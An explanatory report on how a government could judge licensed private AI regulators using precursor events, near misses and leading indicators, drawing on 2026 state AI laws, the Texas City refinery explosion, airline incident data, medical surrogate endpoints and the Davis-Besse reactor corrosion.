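# Judging private AI regulators by near misses, precursor events and safety indicators

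## What is a private AI regulator, and why judge it by warning signs?

A private AI regulator is a non-government body that a government licenses to set and enforce safety requirements for AI developers, who pay for its services. It is one of several proposals to have licensed organisations oversee AI, instead of a public agency that writes the technical rules itself. In 2026 California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws that give private auditors or verifiers a formal role in AI safety, though none adopted the full scheme.

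A government that licenses a private AI regulator needs a way to tell whether the regulator is doing its job. Supporters of private regulation want to judge it by results, which works where harm is common enough to count. But the worst harms people fear from AI, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, are rare or have never happened. The government would therefore have to rely on earlier evidence: near misses, indicators of poor safety, or direct tests of the regulator.

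### The regulatory-markets model

The fullest account of the scheme comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They circulated a first version in December 2019 as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and reworked it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The law journal *Jurimetrics* published the latest version in 2026.

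Hadfield and Clark start from two complaints about how governments regulate technology. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a goal such as "safe" or "fair" into requirements that an engineer can follow, especially as the technology changes. The second, the democratic deficit, is that governments usually leave the detail to industry standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers employed by the companies that will apply the standards. These committees end up making political choices about how much risk to accept and who should bear it, but voters cannot remove them.

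Under their remedy, the government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators in each field. Developers must buy regulation from one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and can switch. The regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, write requirements, monitor their clients and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines. Hadfield and Clark hope above all that the regulators will invent new tools. A regulator of self-driving cars, for instance, might demand access to the data the cars produce and use machine learning to find driving behaviour that raises the risk of accidents. According to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, this system differs from self-regulation because the government, rather than the regulated companies, determines the outcomes.

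Regulators compete for developers on cost and efficiency. To get and keep a licence, every regulator has to show that it achieves the government's outcomes, so developers cannot shop for lower standards. This safeguard works only if the licensing authority (the government body that grants and withdraws licences) can tell when a regulator falls short.

### What would count as a good outcome

Hadfield and Clark allow two kinds of outcome. One is a metric, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a ceiling on the accident rate of self-driving cars. The other is a principle, such as a "reasonably low" incidence of accidents or maintaining public confidence in road safety.

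Before granting a licence, the licensing authority would check whether the regulator's system could meet the goals, and it would keep auditing the regulator afterwards. For self-driving cars, it might track accident rates and estimate how much a particular regulator contributed to any excess. For banks, it could randomly sample transactions from one regulator's clients and look for money laundering. For drones that recognise faces, it could stage attacks on the algorithms and data that the regulator's procedures should protect. The authority could suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that failed. Hadfield and Clark add that for this threat to be believable, there must be enough rival regulators for clients to move to, and perhaps a cap on each regulator's market share.

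Car accidents and illicit payments are frequent, so an authority can collect hundreds of them and compare one regulator's clients with another's. Catastrophes are so rare that even a negligent regulator's clients will most likely cause none during a licence term of a few years. If one did occur, a single case could not show whether the regulator had been careless or unlucky, and the licence review would come too late to protect the victims.

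Hadfield and Clark's own example avoids the problem by measuring something else. It concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Suppose a government wants to reduce the risk that someone uses such a model to make a biological weapon. It would license companies that do red teaming, which means attacking a model to find dangerous behaviour before others do. A group of experts would then assess each company against the principle that its work should warrant "high confidence" that a model would resist state-of-the-art attempts to use it to make non-state actors better at producing listed toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means, and over time they might add specific metrics.

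The article calls this a focus on outcomes, but "outcomes" means something different here than it did for cars. Instead of counting attacks, experts form a belief about an AI model, partly from tests that the regulator itself designed. The article leaves the experts to work out what evidence should change their minds, so the regulatory approach does not yet have its central tool for measuring catastrophic risks.

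### What the new laws require of private overseers

An early draft of California's Senate Bill 813 came closest to the full model. An analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private oversight of AI, as the bill's source. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a version under which the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year periods. Applicants had to present a plan ensuring "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the models they certified. In return, courts hearing suits over injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions.

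The governor signed what remained on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, sets no outcome metric for the overseer. It instructs the state's Government Operations Agency to write, by January 1, 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and metrics. The agency must also draw up procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and the statute lists what those procedures have to consider:

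- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

All six concern how the organisation behaves, not what later happened with the AI systems it assessed. The annual report that each organisation must give the state covers its methods, governance and funding. Because the list is a minimum, the agency could add a measure of results, though it would have to devise the measure itself, or could treat a record of missed dangers as evidence of incompetence. The statute also does not require developers to hire a verifier, whereas Hadfield and Clark's market depends on compulsory purchase.

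A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, regulates AI auditing more broadly. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register with the same agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not audit its own work or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area of the client's business within the previous twelve months. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisions on registration, reporting and removal don't contain an outcome metric either.

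An earlier version of AB 1405 required auditors to supply documentation substantiating any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. The enacted version requires only "a description of the basis" for such claims. A description is weaker evidence of whether an audit finds what it should, though the change may reflect how little evidence exists. Opponents of the 2025 version, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had argued that the bill would impose audits before comprehensive standards were in place, according to a California Legislature analysis.

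Illinois Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires frontier AI developers to retain an independent auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that this requirement goes further than the frontier AI laws of California and New York. It takes effect on January 1, 2028 and applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes an annual compliance audit, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit assesses the developer's compliance with the statute, but does not by itself give the state a way to assess the auditor.

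The Illinois act may still produce some of the data needed for one. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

Other governments are moving in the same direction. Connecticut's law creates a pilot scheme in which a state department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. This is closer to the original model than anything California enacted. But MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, judged that federal legislation was stalled in September, and it expects more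 states to follow California next year.

### Would developers choose the most lenient regulator?

The accounts of Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act come from the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which criticises such schemes because under most of them the developer chooses and pays the organisation that certifies it. A verifier that finds too many problems risks losing the client to a more lenient competitor, so it has a financial incentive not to be strict.

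California's SB 813 permits payment at reasonable market rates but forbids terms that tie payment to the result of the assessment. But both sides know that the developer can still hire a different assessor the following year.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might collaborate with their clients to cheat on the government's goals. Their main reply is that a regulator that wins business by being lax will lose its licence to operate, provided the government checks results and acts on them. They add that rival regulators have a reason to expose cheats, and that watching perhaps five or ten regulators is easier than watching a thousand companies.

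Hadfield and Clark also name two cases in which private checking failed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had protection from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator's oversight was badly underfunded. They read both as failures by governments to supervise, and conclude that their model needs well-funded supervision but cannot supply the political will for it. A sceptic could go further and conclude that governments tend to stop supervising work once they hand it over.

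Hadfield and Clark concede that a field with two or three companies can hardly support several competing regulators. Frontier AI has few large developers, so the ratio of ten regulators to a thousand companies would not apply, and each regulator would depend heavily on every client.

The Institute for Law & AI instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk pays for the mistake out of its own capital, which gives it a reason to be strict that a hired verifier lacks. This is a serious advantage for harms that produce regular claims. For catastrophes, the insurer faces the same shortage of data as a licensing authority and has to set a premium for a loss it may never have seen, so it would probably look for the same early signs of danger. If the loss exceeded the insurer's capital, others would bear part of the cost, which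 weakens the insurer's incentive to be strict about the largest risks.

The critics are therefore right about where the incentives lead unless the licensing authority can measure private regulators' work well enough to detect when it is poor. If it can, the threat of losing a licence is credible and competition on price does little damage.

### The vocabulary of warning signs

Fire safety in a block of flats can illustrate the terms. The landlord pays a private firm to inspect the building, and the city council licenses the firm. The catastrophe to avoid is a fire that kills many residents.

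A **precursor event** is an event or degraded condition that removes some of the barriers between normal operation and a catastrophe. A **near miss** is a precursor event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose a pan catches fire in a flat. The smoke alarm has a dead battery and someone has wedged the fire door open, but a neighbour smells the smoke and puts the fire out. The fire is a near miss. The dead battery and the wedged door were already precursor events before the fire started.

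The council could also track figures over time. The number of overdue alarm repairs is a **leading indicator**, a measure meant to change before harm occurs. The number of fire injuries per year is a **lagging indicator**, which counts harm that has already happened. Suppose the council now renews the inspection firm's licence only if at least 95% of the alarms in its buildings work. The share of working alarms has become a **proxy target**, a measurable quantity the council uses to judge the firm instead of the rate of deadly fires, which is what it cares about. The firm might respond by making buildings safer, or it might change batteries the day before the count and ignore the fire doors.

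A number in this story may describe an event, a building or the inspection firm, and the three are easy to confuse. How close the pan fire came to killing someone describes only that evening. The building's safety depends on every door, alarm and staircase in it, and on luck only in the short run. The quality of the inspector's work is separate from both. A new concrete block with careful tenants may go decades without a fire even if the inspector never visits, while a diligent inspector who has taken on the oldest timber houses in the city may still see fires.

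The same holds for AI. An incident report filed under the Illinois act describes an event. A Chinese technical standard that Hadfield and Clark discuss requires a generative model to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. These percentages describe a developer's product. Neither the report nor the percentages show how well the regulator did its work, so to decide on its licence, the authority would also need to know what the regulator saw, what it missed and what it made the developer change.

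## What makes a warning sign a valid stand-in for a disaster?

A licensing authority that counts precursor events instead of catastrophes assumes that fewer precursors mean fewer catastrophes. Whether that is true depends on how often a precursor turns into a catastrophe, which varies by kind of event and may also vary by regulator.

### From precursor events to catastrophes

Suppose the authority sorts precursor events into types, so that each event belongs to exactly one type and every catastrophe begins as one of these events. The catastrophe rate is then a sum:

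catastrophe rate = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + r₃p₃ + …

Here r₁ is the number of type 1 events per year, and p₁ is their conditional probability of catastrophe, the chance that any one of them ends in catastrophe. The equation is true by definition if the list of types is complete. If a catastrophe can happen in a way nobody listed, the equation is missing a term, and no count of precursor events would reveal it.

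Suppose the fire inspection firm's buildings have 20 kitchen fires a year behind closed fire doors and one with the door wedged open. One in 10,000 closed-door fires kills many residents, compared with 80 in 10,000 open-door fires. The open-door fires are under 5% of the fires but account for 80% of the risk of such a disaster. The table shows what happens if the firm hands out cooking timers, which halve the closed-door fires, and what happens if it also tests stairwell alarms less often to pay for the timers.

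| | Closed-door fires per year × chance of disaster | Open-door fires per year × chance of disaster | All fires per year | Deadly fires per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 × 0.0001 | 1 × 0.008 | 21 | 0.010 |
| With timers | 10 × 0.0001 | 1 × 0.008 | 11 | 0.009 |
| With timers, fewer alarm tests | 10 × 0.0001 | 1 × 0.012 | 11 | 0.013 |

The timers cut the number of fires by almost half but the risk of a deadly fire by only a tenth. If the firm also runs fewer alarm tests, it reports the same drop in fires, but the risk of a deadly one rises by 30%. Even without cheating, a regulator under pressure to lower a count will probably start with the events that are easiest to prevent, which may not be the dangerous ones.

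### How much time precursor counts save

Precursor events are still attractive because there are so many more of them. Suppose one private regulator's clients average 20 precursor events a year and another's average 10. If the events are independent and each regulator's underlying rate is steady, the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. Over T years, the expected gap between the two totals is 10T, and the standard deviation of the gap is the square root of 30T. The gap becomes statistically significant at the 5% level when it reaches 1.96 standard deviations:

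T = 1.96² × (20 + 10) / (20 − 10)² ≈ 1.2 years

If the authority counts catastrophes instead, and the two regulators' clients average 0.01 and 0.005 a year, the same formula gives a wait of about 2,300 years. One regulator's rate is still double the other's, but the wait is 2,000 times longer because catastrophes are 2,000 times rarer than precursor events.

Both figures are optimistic, because with records of that length the authority would detect the difference only about half the time. Chance would often leave the observed gap below the threshold. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take roughly 2.4 years of precursor events or 4,700 years of catastrophes. Precursor events also carry less information when they share a cause, such as one faulty part installed at fifty plants, than when they are independent.

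A count of disasters can be a very misleading measure of an airline's safety. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang calculate that an airline averaging one fatal accident per decade has a 37% chance of having none in a given decade and a 26% chance of having more than one. They also describe a 1997 scheme that gave airlines letter grades based on their fatal accidents per departure. An airline with 200,000 departures and no fatal accidents got an A, but it would have got an F if a single passenger had died in one accident.

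Counting precursor events is a faster way to compare regulators only if a precursor is equally likely to end in catastrophe under each of them. Suppose one regulator's clients have 20 events a year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, while the other's have 10, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Both regulators then have a catastrophe rate of 0.01 a year. After a few years the authority would probably find a significant difference in their event counts and might penalise the regulator with more events, although their clients are equally dangerous.

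Ranking regulators by their number of events can still give the right order when some events are more dangerous than others. A regulator with half as many events as another is still the safer one if its events are, on average, less than twice as dangerous. But the authority cannot tell from the counts alone whether this holds, and waiting to see how many events end in catastrophe brings back the delay it wanted to avoid. It can instead use a model of how barriers fail to calculate the probability that an event will end in catastrophe, as nuclear engineers do.

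### Heinrich's triangle

Many safety managers have in effect assumed that the probabilities are constant. The idea goes back to H. W. Heinrich's book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, the source of a well-known triangle with many minor incidents at the base and a few severe injuries at the top. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) summarises the assumption as the belief that injuries of different severity occur in fixed ratios and have the same underlying causes.

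The claim that minor and severe accidents occur in a fixed ratio is separate from the claim that they share causes, and a regulator needs the second. A building site might record 300 cut fingers for every fatal fall, year after year. If the manager hands out better gloves, the ratio will change, because the gloves will reduce cuts but won't prevent falls. Under the common-cause hypothesis, minor and severe accidents come from the same faults, such as poor training or rushed work, so a manager who corrects the faults behind the minor accidents also prevents severe ones.

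The hypothesis is most plausible when minor and severe events happen through the same physical process. A spanner that falls from a scaffold may land on the ground, bruise a shoulder or kill someone, depending largely on luck. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on similar reasoning in 1996, when it compared major airlines on all their accidents and incidents without separating out the fatal ones.

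Hallowell and his colleagues tested this assumption in construction. They used the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of work injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 people. Ten companies supplied monthly counts of these incidents, deaths and hours worked. The researchers found no association between the incident rate and deaths. They attributed 96% to 98% of the variation in the rate to chance, and needed at least 100 months of data to forecast a company's future rate reasonably well from its past rate.

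One problem is that even minor injuries are too rare at most companies to compare their safety reliably. A firm with seven recordable incidents in 980,000 hours of work has a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, and one with 24 in six million hours has a rate of 0.8. Hallowell and colleagues calculate 95% confidence intervals of 0.69 to 2.95 for the first firm and 0.54 to 1.19 for the second, so the difference could easily be luck.

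The report's result on deaths deserves more caution. It puts the dataset at 3.26 trillion hours of work over 15 years, which cannot be right, since it would mean about 11 million full-time workers at each of the ten companies. Deaths are also rare enough that the analysis could have missed a moderate association. Even the absence of an association would not establish the report's claim that deaths "occur for different reasons". Still, the study undermines treating a falling injury rate as evidence that the risk of death is falling.

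### The Texas City refinery explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any, and faulty instruments failed to show the rising level. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. Vapour from the liquid ignited, and the explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

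The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board concluded in 2007 that BP had misjudged the danger because its rate of personal injuries was very low. The rate mostly reflected personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips and falls. It was a poor measure of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP's goals and rewards focused on personal safety, and its injury rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury.

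Better warning signs were available. In the years before the explosion, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most startups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, investigated these events. They were precursor events on the same route that led to the explosion, so they were far more likely to lead to catastrophe than a worker tripping on a step. Counting the releases and the trips together would have obscured the eight serious releases.

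The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. According to the CSB, this drew attention away from rarer, catastrophic accidents. OSHA inspected Texas City several times before the explosion, mostly after deaths there, but did not recognise that a disaster was likely. A licensing authority that chose the wrong proxy could likewise send its auditors to the wrong regulators.

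A single refinery, studied because it exploded, cannot show how often refineries with low injury rates have poor process safety. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up under the former secretary of state James Baker, found significant process safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel said that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel also warned that a long period without a process accident does not necessarily mean that all is well, and can make people complacent.

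The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard for process safety indicators in 2010. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes its four tiers, two suitable for nationwide public reporting and two for use inside a plant. Since 2021 the standard has required companies to weight events by severity. BP began to track fires, leaks and overdue inspections. These measures are much more closely related to explosions than sprained ankles are, but their widespread use does not show that they predict explosions.

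### Do airlines with more incidents have more fatal accidents?

Barnett and Wang put this question to major US airlines, using data from January 1990 to March 1996. For each airline they compared the rate of nonfatal events with the risk of death for a passenger on a randomly chosen flight. If incidents were a good proxy, the two should have risen together. Instead, every correlation was negative:

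| Type of nonfatal event | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Passengers were, if anything, safer on airlines with more nonfatal events, and this pattern was strongest for the most serious events. Barnett and Wang conclude that data on nonfatal events do not help measure an airline's current safety, although they think safety professionals should still study each event to learn from it.

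The conclusion is stronger than the data support. Barnett and Wang report no significance tests for the correlations, and their sample was small because they counted only airlines with over $1 billion in annual revenue as major. More seriously, their measure of fatal risk was mostly noise. Elsewhere in the same article, they find that the differences in death risk between the seven largest established airlines from 1987 to 1996 could plausibly be due to chance. USAir's risk was about five times that of its rivals in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If the airlines were equally safe, even a perfect indicator would show no correlation with their fatal accidents. The study therefore does not support using incident counts as a proxy, but it cannot show that they are worthless.

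According to the Flight Safety Foundation article, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at major US airlines between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while passengers' risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level. The risk of death per reported event therefore fell to a sixth. Aircraft and crews may have become better at surviving trouble, or airlines may have started reporting more trivial events. In either case, an authority that judged safety by the number of reports would have concluded that flying was becoming more dangerous.

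Neither this study nor the construction study tests whether a high incident rate at one airline or plant predicts a severe accident there in later years, which is the comparison a licensing authority most needs. Barnett and Wang compared events from the same period. Hallowell and his colleagues tested forecasts of injury rates.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug trial would take too long to show whether patients live longer. They may instead measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which changes sooner than the outcome patients care about.

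A surrogate can predict death in untreated patients and still mislead doctors about whether a treatment saves lives. Suppose that, after a heart attack, 10% of patients with many irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 4% of patients with few. A new drug suppresses the irregular beats in everyone who takes it, so doctors might expect the death rate in the first group to fall to 4%. But if the drug also damages the heart in some other way and kills a further 8%, the death rate will rise to 12% even though every patient has fewer irregular beats. Having few irregular beats would no longer indicate a low risk of death, because the drug also affects survival in a way that the number of irregular beats doesn't measure.

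The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria to rule this out. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate must predict the true outcome. The most demanding criterion is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate reading, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict that outcome.

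For private regulators, the "treatment" is the regulator, the surrogate is the number of precursor events and the true outcome is catastrophe. The most demanding criterion then becomes:

P(catastrophe | number of precursor events, regulator) = P(catastrophe | number of precursor events)

This is the earlier condition that a precursor event be equally likely to lead to catastrophe under every regulator. When it holds, the authority can judge a regulator's effect on catastrophes from the number of precursor events alone. That number is not enough if one regulator's clients have weaker backup systems, because each of their precursor events is more likely to end in catastrophe.

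### What a proxy target has to pass

The criteria suggest three tests for any measure that a licensing authority might use.

The measure should have an **association** with disasters, meaning that companies or regulators that score worse on it have more catastrophes, or more of the most severe events that are common enough to count. Injury rates failed this test in the construction study, and incident rates did not pass it among US airlines.

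**The score should predict later severe events.** A correlation within the same period is weaker evidence, because an accident can itself raise the score. After a serious fire, for example, inspectors look harder and find more faults, so buildings that had fires would have more recorded faults even if the faults had given no warning.

**Response to intervention.** When a regulator improves the score, the risk of catastrophe should fall by about as much as the score implies. The cooking timers and the imaginary heart drug both failed this test. This test matters most for licensing, because a licence that depends on a number gives the regulator a reason to change that number in the easiest way available. A model's refusal rate on a set of dangerous questions might predict misuse quite well before any licence depends on it, then lose its predictive value once regulators help their clients train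 models on similar questions. Data collected before the measure became a target cannot rule this out.

Medical researchers can check a surrogate against trials that ran long enough to count deaths. A licensing authority has no equivalent record of AI catastrophes, so it would have to test its measures against less extreme harm. For instance, it could give some randomly chosen developers an extra inspection aimed at improving the score, then see whether they had fewer serious incidents than the rest. Even if they did, the inspection might have prevented those incidents without affecting the causes of the rare event that the authority fears most.

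## How did a reactor rated as a good performer come close to an accident?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rated the country's commercial reactors since April 2000 through the Reactor Oversight Process, which combines indicators from plant owners with inspectors' findings. The NRC uses the ratings to decide how closely to watch each reactor. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had received only the best rating under this process when, in March 2002, workers discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor.

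### The Reactor Oversight Process

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the process in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), its investigation of Davis-Besse. The NRC divides safety into areas called cornerstones, such as the barriers that contain radioactive material and emergency readiness. Plant owners report performance indicators, including how often the reactor shuts down unexpectedly, how often important systems fail and how much coolant leaks. NRC inspectors, some of them stationed permanently at the plant, check equipment, maintenance and emergency plans. They cannot check everything, so they concentrate on what the NRC considers most important to safety.

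When inspectors find a violation, the NRC estimates how much it has reduced the plant's margin of safety. Indicators and findings then receive a colour. Green means acceptable performance and very low risk, while white, yellow and red stand for increasingly serious problems. The colours determine a reactor's place in the Action Matrix, a table with five columns that set the NRC's response. The ratings for the past two years come from Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026):

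| Category | NRC's response | Reactors in 2024 | Reactors in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee Response | Routine ("baseline") inspection | 85 | 90 |
| Regulatory Response | Baseline plus a supplemental inspection | 9 | 5 |
| Degraded Cornerstone | More oversight | 0 | 0 |
| Degraded Performance | More oversight | 0 | 0 |
| Unacceptable Performance | Shutdown | 0 | 0 |

### What does a rating reveal when nearly every reactor passes?

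The five reactors that missed the top category in 2025 had specific faults. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, water had got into the lubricating oil system of an emergency generator. Both reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee lost their top rating because the owner had not maintained the public address system. The ratings give the NRC a reason to send more inspectors to these plants, but they don't rank the other 90 reactors. Those 90 may all be very safe, or the thresholds may be too lenient to separate the safer ones from the rest.

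Even an accurate rating can leave most of the risk in the top category. Suppose each of the five lower-rated reactors were ten times as likely to have a serious accident as each of the 90 top-rated ones. The top-rated reactors would still account for 64% of the total risk, since 90 / (90 + 5 × 10) = 0.64.

The problem is worse for a licensing authority that wants to compare private AI regulators, because each may have only a few clients. Suppose two regulators have ten clients each. Each client of the first has a 5% chance of missing the top category in a given year, and each client of the second has a 10% chance. The first regulator then has a 60% chance of a perfect record that year, and the second has a 35% chance. Both would have perfect records in about one year out of five, and the authority could not tell them apart.

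Small numbers also make trends hard to read. Five reactors missed the top category in 2025, down from nine the year before. Nuclear News calls this an improvement, but a drop of that size could easily be luck. If low ratings occurred independently, the gap between two such years would have to be about seven reactors to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### The hole in the reactor head

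Davis-Besse stands on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo. Its reactor sits in a steel vessel full of hot, highly pressurised water, which cools the fuel. Three barriers separate the fuel from the environment: the metal tubing around it, the vessel and the containment building. An 80-ton steel head closes the top of the vessel, and 69 tubes called nozzles pass through the head, most of them for the rods that control the nuclear reaction.

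The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks, it usually turns to steam immediately and leaves dry crystals that do not corrode steel, but if the acid stays wet, it can corrode carbon steel quickly. A 1987 industry study found that concentrated boric acid could corrode steel by up to four inches a year at the temperatures on the surface of a reactor head.

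At Davis-Besse, some of the nozzles cracked and coolant leaked onto the head. Boric acid then ate away the steel for at least four years, according to the NRC's inspection team. When the plant shut down for refuelling and inspection in February 2002, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head. They found a cavity while repairing a cracked nozzle. FirstEnergy's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), the plant owner's report on the causes, describes the cavity as about 6.6 inches long and up to five inches wide. Only a stainless steel lining, about 0.3 inches thick, remained at the bottom.

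Inspectors had been looking for cracked nozzles, and nobody expected a cavity. A US Energy Department summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, attributes the discovery to chance.

The lining had held back the coolant, although it was not designed to bear the pressure. It had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, coolant would have escaped from the vessel and backup systems would have had to cool the fuel. If those had failed too, the core would probably have melted.

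FirstEnergy concluded that the reactor's pressure boundary would have been expected to hold in the condition workers found it. In a preliminary analysis two years later, the NRC estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, but warned that it knew little about how fast the corrosion and cracks would have grown. The NRC later scored Davis-Besse under a separate programme that calculates how likely such precursor events were to lead to core damage.

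### A leak far below the limit

Coolant leakage was one of the indicators that plant owners reported, so the Reactor Oversight Process did measure something related to the damage. Separately, the plant's operating rules limited leakage from unidentified sources to one gallon per minute. GAO gives FirstEnergy's measurements, along with the company's later estimate of the leak beside the cavity:

| Period or source | Unidentified leakage, gallons per minute | Share of the limit |
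|---|---|---|
| 1995 to mid-1998 | 0.06 or less | 6% or less |
| Mid-1998 to the 1999 repair | Up to 0.8 | Up to 80% |
| After the 1999 repair | 0.15 to 0.25 | 15% to 25% |
| Cracked nozzle beside the cavity | 0.025 | 2.5% |

A faulty relief valve caused most of the increase in leakage in 1998. FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, and the NRC concluded that the company had reduced the leakage effectively. But the leak rate stayed at two and a half to four times its old level. Inspectors knew this but did not pursue it aggressively, because the rate was still well below the limit.

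The leak that mattered was too small to exceed the limit. At 0.025 gallons per minute, it came to 36 gallons a day, while the limit allowed 1,440. The reactor's rules separately prohibited any leakage through the pressure boundary, which includes the vessel head, and required a shutdown within 36 hours if the operator found some. But the operator could estimate leakage only by comparing how much coolant the system should contain with how much it did contain, and the result varied so much from day to day that it was sometimes negative.

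An alarm based on the plant's own history, rather than a fixed limit, would have gone off in 1999 and justified a search for the cause. It would not have pointed to the reactor head, though, and might have led engineers to the wrong place. The estimated leak at the damaged nozzle was less than a third of the lasting increase in leakage, so other sources probably accounted for most of it.

Davis-Besse received only green designations from April 2000, when the new process began, until the corrosion was discovered in March 2002. None of the NRC's assessments in those two years mentioned leakage or any other sign of corrosion. The corrosion probably began before the new process did, and the NRC had also consistently called the owner a good performer in its earlier assessments, which had no colours and relied on inspection results and other information. The new indicators therefore cannot be entirely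 to blame for the failure.

### What the inspectors saw

The acid left plenty of evidence that did not appear in the leakage figures. Before 1998, the coolers that circulate air in the containment building seldom needed cleaning. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers cleaned boric acid out of them 28 times. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but from 1998 to 2002 boric acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times. The filters also collected dark particles of iron oxide, a sign that steel was corroding somewhere. NRC inspection reports in 1999 described this as a "distraction to plant personnel".

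A FirstEnergy official said that during the refuelling shutdown in 2000 he showed a resident NRC inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the reactor vessel head. The inspector did not recall seeing the report but had no reason to doubt the official. He told GAO that even if he had seen the photographs, he would not have thought the condition significant. He did not know what it might mean, and he assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy recorded that workers had cleaned the head, but some of the deposits remained.

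The NRC as an organisation knew more than its inspectors at the plant. It had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and in 1988 it asked owners of this type of reactor to set up corrosion control programmes. But the regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 shutdown did not know about the NRC's notices on the subject. Inspectors also did not report some of what they saw because they considered it unimportant, so it never reached specialists who might have recognised the danger.

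The NRC had also found FirstEnergy's corrosion programme inadequate in 1999, after acid ate through several bolts on a valve. Inspectors approved the company's plan to improve the programme but never checked whether the company had carried out the remaining steps. Inspectors had rarely had time to use the NRC's procedure for inspecting such programmes, and the agency dropped it after adopting the Reactor Oversight Process.

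Davis-Besse's good reputation made further checks less likely. GAO found that plants with a good reputation received much less attention at the NRC's regional assessment meetings, while the regional office sent its staff to plants with known problems. Under the new process, inspectors also could not go beyond the baseline inspections without a finding worse than green, according to working notes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002). The baseline did not cover structures or passive components, such as the reactor vessel, which work without moving. The notes also mention too few hours for boric acid inspections.

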